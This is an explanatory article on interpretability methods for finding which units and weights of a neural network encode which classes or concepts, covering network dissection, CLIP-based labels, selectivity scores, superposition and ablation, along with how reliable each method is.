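# Which weights of a neural network encode which classes or features: methods, evidence and reliability

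## What it means for a weight to encode a class

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, most of them multipliers called weights. Training sets their values by repeated correction on examples, and no engineer decides what each weight will do. Researchers therefore study the trained network to find out, and conclude, for example, that some weights encode "ski resort" and others encode the capital of France. Such a conclusion, called an assignment, ties a set of units or weights to a class (one of the labels a classifier can output), a concept (a property people have a name for, such as "snow", whether or not the training labels mention it) or a fact. Reliable assignments would let an engineer delete a class or a fact from a trained network by changing only the weights responsible for it, or cut out the part that recognises a class and use it elsewhere.

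Both uses turn on the word "encodes", which people apply to several quite different findings.

### Units, weight rows and logits

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, a typical image classifier of its time, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network's first thirteen layers are convolutional. Each slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each channel counts as one unit, as does each hidden neuron in the fully connected layers that follow. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. The last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each of the 365 classes, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

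Reduced to one hidden layer, the arithmetic is short. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

Unit *j* computes its activation by multiplying the input *x* by its weight row *w<sub>j</sub>*, adding a bias *b<sub>j</sub>* and applying a nonlinear function σ, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The outgoing column *a<sub>j</sub>* sets how much of the activation goes to each output.

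Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, contain the same arrangement. In the standard layout that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the network carries a vector *h* for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. An attention block moves information between tokens. An MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, then adds

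$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The hidden units are between the two matrices. Row *j* of *W<sub>1</sub>* determines when unit *j* is active, and column *j* of *W<sub>2</sub>* determines what it adds to the stream. Many current models use a gated variant, in which each hidden unit has two incoming rows and multiplies their results. A final matrix turns the stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, so the "classes" of a language model are the possible next tokens.

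Assigning a class to a unit also assigns it to the unit's weights, because a unit consists only of its weights and bias. The incoming row of weights and the bias determine what activates the unit, and the outgoing column determines what its activation does. One channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 4,608 incoming weights (a 3-by-3 filter over 512 channels) and about 200,000 outgoing ones. When Bau and colleagues report that unit 150 detects airplanes, the claim is therefore about some 205,000 weights.

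A row of weights has no meaning in isolation. It is a list of multipliers for the activations of the layer below, so the same row would detect something else if that layer were different. Only the last layer's rows are assigned to classes by construction, as with the row that produces the "ski resort" logit, while rows in earlier layers have no predefined assignment.

### Four claims in one word

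In the weakest sense, a unit encodes a class if its activation differs when the class is present, so that an observer could predict the class from it. The claim that the network uses the unit is causal, and establishing it requires changing the activation and observing a change downstream. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, stresses this difference. An internal state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on what the system does.

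*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranked the 768 dimensions of a multilingual language model by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Two of the rankings came from classifiers trained to read the attribute off the activations. The third simply compared average activations between, say, singular and plural words. This third ranking did not excel when the test was reading the attribute off the chosen units, but it did better than the other two when the test was altering those units and observing the model's predictions. The units that held the information overlapped only partly with the units that the model used.

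Necessity and sufficiency are stronger forms of use. A set of units is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own. Barez and colleagues turn both into ratios:

- Necessity is 1 minus the performance that remains after ablation (switching the set off without retraining), divided by the original performance.
- Sufficiency is the performance that remains after switching off everything except the set, again divided by the original.

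People who edit weights also call an edit sufficient when changing those weights, and no others, brings about the intended change.

A useful assignment must be specific as well as necessary, meaning that removing the weights should harm the target and little else. Necessity alone is not enough, because removing an entire layer would score a perfect 1 on it for almost any class. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the size of the change on the target divided by the summed changes on the target and a list of control behaviours, so the result depends on which behaviours are listed. They also ask for a control that applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen units. If this does as much damage, the selected units are no more important to the target than random ones.

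### A network of three units

A made-up network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. It has two classes, A and B, and three hidden units, *h1*, *h2* and *h3*. All three equal 1 on inputs of class A and 0 on inputs of class B. Logit A is *h1* + *h2*, and logit B is fixed at 0.8. Unit *h3* has an outgoing weight of 0.

On an input of class A, logit A is 2 and the network answers A. Removing either *h1* or *h2* alone lowers logit A to 1, which is still above 0.8, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both lowers logit A to 0, and the answer changes to B. Removing *h3* has no effect.

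| Set | Responds to A | Used | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h1* alone | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *h2* alone | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *h1* and *h2* together | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *h3* alone | yes | no | no | no |

The pair is also specific, because inputs of class B never activated it in the first place.

Anyone who looked only at activations would rank *h3* equal to the other two. Theiss and colleagues added, copied and rescaled units in small networks, producing pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, although the patterns of which inputs produce similar activations are nearly uncorrelated between the two networks.

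The necessity of *h1* for class A depends on the measure used. It is 0 if measured by accuracy, because removing *h1* changes no answers on class A, and 0.5 if measured by the size of logit A, which drops from 2 to 1. An experimenter who removed units one at a time and recorded only the answers would conclude that no unit matters to class A.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this kind of arrangement an OR gate, since either path is enough. They prove that searches which start from the intact network and remove parts cannot recover the whole gate. A search that starts with both units off does recover it, because restoring either one raises logit A past 0.8. But this reverse search misses AND gates, in which neither unit has any effect until both are on.

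Bau and colleagues measured how well VGG-16 distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%.

| Units of the last convolutional layer | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

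So the twenty units are close to both necessary and sufficient, though they did not act on their own, because the twelve convolutional layers below them and the fully connected layers above were still working. They also look specific, but the overall loss of 0.7 points is an average over 365 classes, so accuracy could have dropped heavily in a handful of them.

### Why one class rarely has one unit

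The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and none is specific to ski resorts. This layer represents the class as a combination of units, which researchers call a distributed representation, and those units serve other scenes as well. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a named concept tended to be important to many classes, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. Some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", were also matched by more than one unit.

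Tree and snow detectors each respond to one concept, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Deleting such a neuron to remove one of these concepts from the network would also damage how it handles the other three.

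The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions arranged in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. Rare features seldom occur together, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of this interference. Networks with more dimensions can pack features far more efficiently, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of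 dimensions.

When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, it is hard to map individual weights to individual features. However the pentagon is rotated, at least four of the features have a component along each dimension, so removing either dimension damages nearly all of them.

How likely a single unit is to correspond to a feature also depends on where the unit is in the network. In convolutional layers and inside MLP blocks, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated it and undid the rotation in the neighbouring weights, the model would behave identically, so labelling a single coordinate of the stream is arbitrary.

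In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) searched TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for units that respond to only one concept. They used hospital records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Most units showed no marked preference for any code, and the most selective reached 0.73 on a scale where 1 means responding to one code exclusively. The units were outputs of whole layers, which may have been the less promising place to search if Elhage and colleagues are right.

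Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units do not prove it, and cite 2024 work in which such units arose even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own.

Redundancy causes a different problem because several sets of weights can each be sufficient for the same class. Theiss and colleagues show that redundancy can be added without changing the network's output for any input, by splitting a unit into copies that have the same incoming row and whose outgoing columns add up to the original column.

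The amount of redundancy in trained networks is less settled. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically join backup paths for the same function. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that in Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell data, removing two related features together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each separately. For three features, the ratio was 0.59. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but it is a different kind of overlap from that of *h1* and *h2*, where removing either one alone changed no answers and removing both changed them all.

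Some cases also have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the connections that a search had identified as handling animacy, then searching again among those that remained. The second search found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### Unit numbers mean nothing across networks

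The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum in the formula above, so swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming rows, biases and outgoing columns, doesn't change what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) traces it to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and notes that it also holds for convolutional networks and transformers. In a convolutional network, it applies only to whole channels, because shuffling the positions inside a filter changes the network's behaviour (*Universal Neural Functionals*, 2024). A layer of 512 channels therefore has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

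In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming row and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing column by ten also leaves the network's output unchanged, so the size of a weight row does not measure importance on its own.

"Unit 150 detects airplanes" is therefore a statement about one trained network. If the same architecture is trained again from a different random start, unit 150 could detect something else, and unit 12 or several units together might detect airplanes. Comparing assignments between the two networks requires pairing their units by what they do.

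## Labelling units by what activates them

The easiest way to assign a concept to a unit is to run many inputs through the network, find those that activate the unit most strongly and look for what they share. This requires no changes to the network, and software can process every unit in a layer at once. The label assigns a concept only in the weakest sense, by describing what the unit responds to. Even that description is hard to get right, and the best single-concept labels explain only a small part of a typical unit's behaviour.

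### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned the idea into a procedure that needs no person to inspect the images. The 2020 version, which Bau and colleagues applied to the VGG-16 scene classifier described above, has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the network and record each unit's activation map, the grid of values it produces for an image. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
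2. Set a threshold for each unit so that its activation exceeds the threshold at 1% of all positions across all images. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. Mark where each concept on a list appears in the images. A segmentation model, which sorts pixels into categories, does this for 1,825 concepts.
4. Measure how well the active region overlaps with each concept's region, and label the unit with the best match.

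The 2017 original used the top 0.5% of activations and a list of 1,197 concepts, most of which people had marked by hand.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. For unit *u* and concept *c*,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \text{ and } a_u(x,p) > t_u\,]}{P[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \text{ or } a_u(x,p) > t_u\,]}$$

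Here *a<sub>u</sub>(x,p)* is the unit's activation at position *p* of image *x*, *t<sub>u</sub>* is its threshold, and *s<sub>c</sub>(x,p)* is 1 where the concept is present. The probabilities are taken over all positions in all images.

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total, so that the active region has 1,000. With made-up counts for three concepts:

| Concept | Pixels showing it | Of these, in the active region | Pixels in either region | IoU |
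|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1,500 | 400 | 2,100 | 19.0% |
| Sky | 30,000 | 550 | 30,450 | 1.8% |
| Wheel | 100 | 90 | 1,010 | 8.9% |

The unit gets the label "airplane". Sky fills more of the active region than airplanes do, but it also fills tens of thousands of pixels where the unit is inactive. Wheels are almost always inside the active region, but they cover little of it.

The active region is fixed at 1% of the pixels, which also limits the score. Sky covers 30% of the pixels here, so its IoU can't exceed 1/30, however closely the unit tracks it. A concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels can't exceed 1/10. A low IoU can therefore mean that the unit matches the concept poorly, or just that the concept is very common or very rare.

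In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found units matching 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts, 25. The network had learned to respond to objects even though its training labels named only scenes.

Unit 150, the airplane unit, has an IoU of only 9.0%, but the reference is rough, since the segmentation model averages an IoU of 23.4% on objects. The researchers also tested whether the unit's peak activation could identify the two airplane classes among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, photographs the network had never seen. A simple threshold reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes it accepted and the share of other images it rejected, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit is thus much better at indicating that an airplane is present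 than at outlining it.

People accepted many of the automatic labels, but they accepted labels written by other people more often. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 images that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and asked whether a label described most of the highlighted patches. They included only units for which people had already found a valid description, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. In that layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there mainly because the concept list had few words for simple patterns.

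### Why units and not other directions

A unit is one axis in the space of a layer's activations, which has infinitely many other directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that single units looked no more meaningful than random combinations of units. If that were generally true, labelling units would be arbitrary, because any other set of axes would give equally good labels.

The 2017 study tested this by multiplying the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of all the old ones. Network dissection of these mixtures found 80% fewer distinct concepts with a matching unit. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

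Rotating a layer's activations destroys no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, retrained the later layers of an AlexNet on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well while one has far more units that match a concept.

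Zhou and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts, although accuracy rose slightly. They suspected that the technique makes the axes easier to rotate during training.

The advantage of single units turned out to depend on the activation function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which invertible matrices *A* can pass through a nonlinearity σ, in the sense that some other matrix *B* satisfies

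$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The only invertible linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Rotations generally don't have this property. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). ReLU therefore acts differently along the layer's own axes than along all other directions.

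If ReLU makes units interpretable, rotation should not reduce the share of labelled units in a network without it. Godfrey and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with a copy trained without the ReLU at the output of each residual block, the point where a block adds its result to the running total. Rotation reduced the share of labelled units in the standard network but not in the modified one. It increased the share in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. Before rotation, both networks without the function had far fewer labelled units than the standard ResNet-50.

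These results fit Elhage and colleagues' distinction between layers with and without a privileged basis. They suggest that labelling individual units makes most sense directly after an activation function such as ReLU.

Further training can also change what a unit responds to. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an AlexNet on scenes after it had been trained on ImageNet objects, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

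### Labels from CLIP and language models

Network dissection can only return concepts from its list. It gave the label "crosswalk" to one AlexNet unit that people had described as "horizontal lines". Later methods replace the marked-up images with models that connect pictures and text. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these methods.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score every image in the test set against every entry in a vocabulary. It then labels the unit with the entry whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. This requires no pixel annotations, so the vocabulary can be any list, such as 3,000 common words. The method discards information about where in the image the unit is active.

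Other methods describe units without a preset vocabulary of labels. MILAN trains a model to write descriptions of the regions that activate a unit. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) uses multimodal and language models to produce a longer description. MAIA is an agent that uses software tools to run experiments on a unit and revises its description as the results come in. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for units inside language models. One language model writes an explanation of a neuron, and another predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

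Most of these methods start from the few inputs that activate a unit most, which can be a very unusual sample. Linear Explanations, a 2024 method also by Oikarinen and Weng, instead fits a weighted combination of concepts to the unit's whole range of activations.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of class selectivity to the same units of AlexNet and got very different answers. One unit, number 1199 in the first fully connected layer, looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies by two popular measures:

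- Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs. Earlier work had called a unit a detector if the share exceeded 75%, and this unit is at 98%.
- Its class-conditional mean activity selectivity is 0.92. This is the average activation on the class minus the average on everything else, divided by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.92 means that the unit responds 24 times as strongly to Monarchs on average.

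But the data set has 1,241 Monarch images, and the top 60 images include only 5% of them. The unit doesn't activate at all for 72 Monarch images. The ratio of averages is so high partly because the unit's activation is exactly zero for more than 80% of all images, which makes the average for "everything else" tiny.

Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also includes other images. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, about 99% of the images that activate the unit are not butterflies. Gale and colleagues also examined more than 5,000 units and found none that responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any image of another class. At best, 8% of a class's images produced a stronger response than all images from other classes. They concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

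Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the airplane result comes from how rare the classes are. Gale and colleagues set the best threshold using a score equal to the hit rate plus the rate of correct rejections, minus 1. Unit 1199 scored 0.82, which is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91%. By the measure used to identify unit 150 as an airplane detector, the butterfly unit is the better detector.

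Only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch, so even a low error rate on the other images produces many more false alarms than there are butterflies. The same would happen with unit 150, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit wrongly accepted other images at the same rate as it wrongly rejected airplanes, then out of 1,000 images, one from each class, it would accept about 1.7 of the two airplanes and about 144 other images.

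Both findings can therefore be true. Such a unit carries a lot of information about its class, and the network can combine it with other units to classify images reliably. Its activation alone is not enough to determine whether a given picture shows an airplane. The unit is likely to be active on many images outside the class, which matters to anyone who plans to edit it.

The objection applies more strongly to some network dissection labels. Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and checked it on photographs from ImageNet. None of the three units met the 75% criterion, and one had no images from the tested bus class among its top 60. The labels came from a different collection of images, which could explain part of the mismatch. That would still be a problem, because a label should also hold for images that weren't used to produce it.

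### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how badly a label can fail on new data. They collected the ten sentences that most activated each of a random selection of neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221 of the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and cases.

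Each set suggests a clear label, and a researcher with only one data set would have no reason to doubt it. The neurons the researchers annotated showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four data sets.

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
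| Random sentences | 14% |

The "neurons" here are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs, which has no elementwise activation function. The work of Godfrey and colleagues gives no reason to expect single coordinates of such a vector to stand out, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden units inside an MLP block.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each data set occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each data set. Similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the ten most extreme ones are likely to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. People are also quick to see patterns, and some annotators reported almost three times as many per set of sentences as others.

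Some directions did keep a meaning across data sets. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each one became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's activations to the highest. Of the neuron-token pairs, 1.9% showed such a trend in all four data sets. By chance, a pair would show a trend in a single data set 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never. But reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find these directions, because each sentence involves several concepts.

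### Which scores can tell a good label from a bad one

Every method so far ranks labels by some score, and the scores differ in which mistakes they can detect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets. The example uses six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the dogs and the cat.

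| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out "pet" as the right label. The first measure can't distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad, and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

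Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The first deletes a random half of a concept's positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of units, both on real units in vision and language models and on simulated ones.

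Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The most common test in the field, in which people see a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits, failed because adding wrong labels lowered its score for 0% of units (first measure in the table). The 2017 study validated network dissection with this test, so the 71% approval rate can't rule out labels that were too broad. IoU, which the study used to choose the labels, is a sounder measure.

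Correlation passed when it was computed on a random sample of inputs, but failed when half the sample was top-activating inputs, as in the work of Bills and colleagues. Failures usually happen because the concept is rare. If it appears in one image in a thousand, a label can get an excellent score that leaves out most of the cases that would show the label is bad.

The researchers also tested the scores on units whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, reaching 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. IoU reached 0.81, and the share of top images that fit the label reached 0.67.

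*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) then used correlation to compare five labelling methods on 100 random units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In the final version, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, paid raters judged whether a concept was present in 180 images for each unit-label pair, with three raters per image. The sample included images with both weak and strong activations. Because the raters made mistakes, the researchers also computed results that combined the ratings with estimates from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

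| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | Vision transformer, ratings only | Both models, ratings combined with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| DnD | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, probably because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the full range of activations. The last column may overstate its lead over CLIP-Dissect, because the scoring there includes SigLIP, which this version of Linear Explanations also uses to choose its labels. In the ratings alone, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

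All the scores are low, which matters more than their ranking. A correlation of 0.21 means that the label accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the unit's activation. In a fully automated comparison, labels that combine several concepts did better, reaching 0.38 for the ResNet-50 and 0.35 for the transformer. This improvement would be expected if many units are polysemantic.

### Testing a label on new images

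One can test a label by generating pictures of the concept and checking whether they activate the unit, instead of scoring the label on existing images. Ji and colleagues do this with a method called SIEVE. It first excludes units that don't respond selectively, which it identifies by comparing the 99th percentile of a unit's activations with the median. For each remaining unit, it groups the 20 images that activate it most by similarity, uses CLIP to propose concepts for each group, and uses an image generator to make pictures of those concepts.

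The images that most strongly activated one unit of a small ResNet suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate, which measures how reliably pictures generated for a label activate the unit, was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat", so SIEVE would reject the first label.

In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, pictures generated from network dissection labels had an average activation rate of 45%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 86% for SIEVE. SIEVE scores higher partly because it discards labels that do badly on the same kind of test. The rates for the other methods are more informative and suggest that pictures of what a published label describes often fail to activate the unit it was assigned to.

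A high activation rate still doesn't show that a label is complete. Pictures of black cats would activate a unit that responds to all cats, so the label "black cat" would pass the test. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based on generated images are biased towards such overly narrow labels. A narrow label is dangerous for anyone hoping to delete a concept, because it leaves out other things the unit responds to.

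### A set of labels instead of one

A method can also report how uncertain a label is. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with the bootstrap. They draw a new data set of the same size from the original images, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. They label the unit using this data set and repeat the process, typically 100 times. They then add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

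Under certain assumptions, the set contains the right concept with a guaranteed minimum probability. If *K* is the number of runs, *k* the number whose label ended up in the set *S*, and *p* an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong label, then

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

With *K* = 100 and *k* = 95, the right-hand side is the probability that at most four runs go wrong. The guarantee is 99.7% if *p* is 1%, and 44% if *p* is 5%.

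The guarantee therefore depends on *p*, which depends on the amount of data and on how far the right concept's score is ahead of the runner-up's. Suppose the score is IoU, the list has 1,197 concepts and the right one leads by 0.05. Reducing *p* to 1% would then take about 9,900 images in which the unit is active or the concept is present, according to Yan and colleagues' error bound. Leads that large can't be common when a unit such as number 150 has a top score of only 0.09. The guarantee also assumes that the right concept is on the list.

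Applied to a ResNet-50, the procedure showed that network dissection gives more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because network dissection uses where in the image a unit activates. CLIP-Dissect's labels were often abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", although it sometimes found a fitting concept that network dissection missed.

Resampling can't reveal the BERT illusion, however. All 100 data sets come from the same original collection, so a neuron that seems to respond to songs in Quora text would probably seem to do so in nearly every run. Showing that it responds to something else in Wikipedia requires data from Wikipedia.

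## Removing units to see which classes suffer

A label describes what activates a unit, but the network may not use that activity. The most direct test is to switch the unit off without retraining (ablation), run the test images again and see which classes the network recognises less accurately. If accuracy falls for bedrooms but not for kitchens, the unit helped the network recognise bedrooms.

Researchers carry out this test in several ways, and some of their disagreements about what units do come from those differences in method.

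### What to put in the unit's place

A unit always outputs some number, so removing it means replacing its activation with a value unrelated to the current input. There are three usual choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, across the whole channel if the layer is convolutional.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a data set.
- Resampled replacement copies the activation that the unit had on some other input, called the donor.

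In a plain ReLU layer, setting a unit's incoming weights and bias to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the unit, so the ablation result also applies to those weights.

The choice can change the conclusion, even in the three-unit network described earlier. Units *h1* and *h2* equal 1 on class A and 0 on class B, logit A is their sum, and logit B is always 0.8. Suppose half of the inputs belong to each class and an experimenter replaces both units at once.

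| Replacement | Logit A | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 on A, 0 on B | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Both values from one random donor | 2 or 0 | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy drops to 50% in all three cases, which indicates that the network needs the pair to tell the classes apart. But the class that loses accuracy depends on the method, so zero ablation suggests that the pair encodes A, while mean ablation suggests that it encodes B. This ambiguity should be smaller in a classifier with hundreds of classes, because a selective unit there is inactive on most inputs and its mean activation is therefore close to zero.

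Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they removed more channels, zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation, so they used it in all their other experiments. A likely reason is that ReLU units often output exactly zero, so the layers above receive many zeros during training, whereas a unit may seldom output its own average.

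### What to measure and what to compare it with

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage to one class. If a network completely stopped recognising one of 365 equally sized classes, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points, or 0.1 points with 1,000 classes. Experimenters therefore have to record accuracy separately for each class.

The baseline for this damage is the damage caused by removing equally many random units. In a matched random control, these units come from the same layers as the selected ones, preferably in several different draws. Stricter controls also match the size of the intervention, because switching off a very active unit changes the next layer's input far more than switching off a nearly silent one. A control made up mostly of nearly silent units therefore sets the baseline too low.

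Some units will look important on a given set of images by chance. If the experimenter picks units by the damage their removal causes, the final measurement should use different images from those used to pick them.

### When the damage is misleading

During training, later layers adapt to a unit's usual activation, so setting the unit to zero can do damage even if the unit carries little information about the class. Suppose a unit's activation is between 9 and 10 on every input. It carries almost no information about the class, but the biases of the next layer have adjusted to an activation of about 9.5. Setting the unit to zero would shift everything downstream, and the network might fail on many classes. Mean ablation would barely change its answers. Morcos and colleagues warn of the same problem for any replacement value that is very unlikely for the unit. Resampling guarantees a value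 the unit really takes, but it can still create impossible combinations, such as a strongly active snow unit in an otherwise ordinary beach scene.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, making an important unit look unimportant. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1. When the researchers removed both units, the network also misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognised after either removal alone, so neither single removal had shown how much it relied on the pair for that digit.

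Later layers can also compensate for a missing unit, which is harder to detect. Suppose a network computes logit A as *h1* + *k*, where *k* is a unit in a later layer that computes ReLU(*h2* − *h1*). On an input of class A, *h1* and *h2* are both 1, so *k* is 0 and *h1* supplies the entire logit. Setting *h1* to 0 raises *k* to 1 and leaves logit A unchanged, whereas removing *h1* from the redundant network lowered the logit from 2 to 1.

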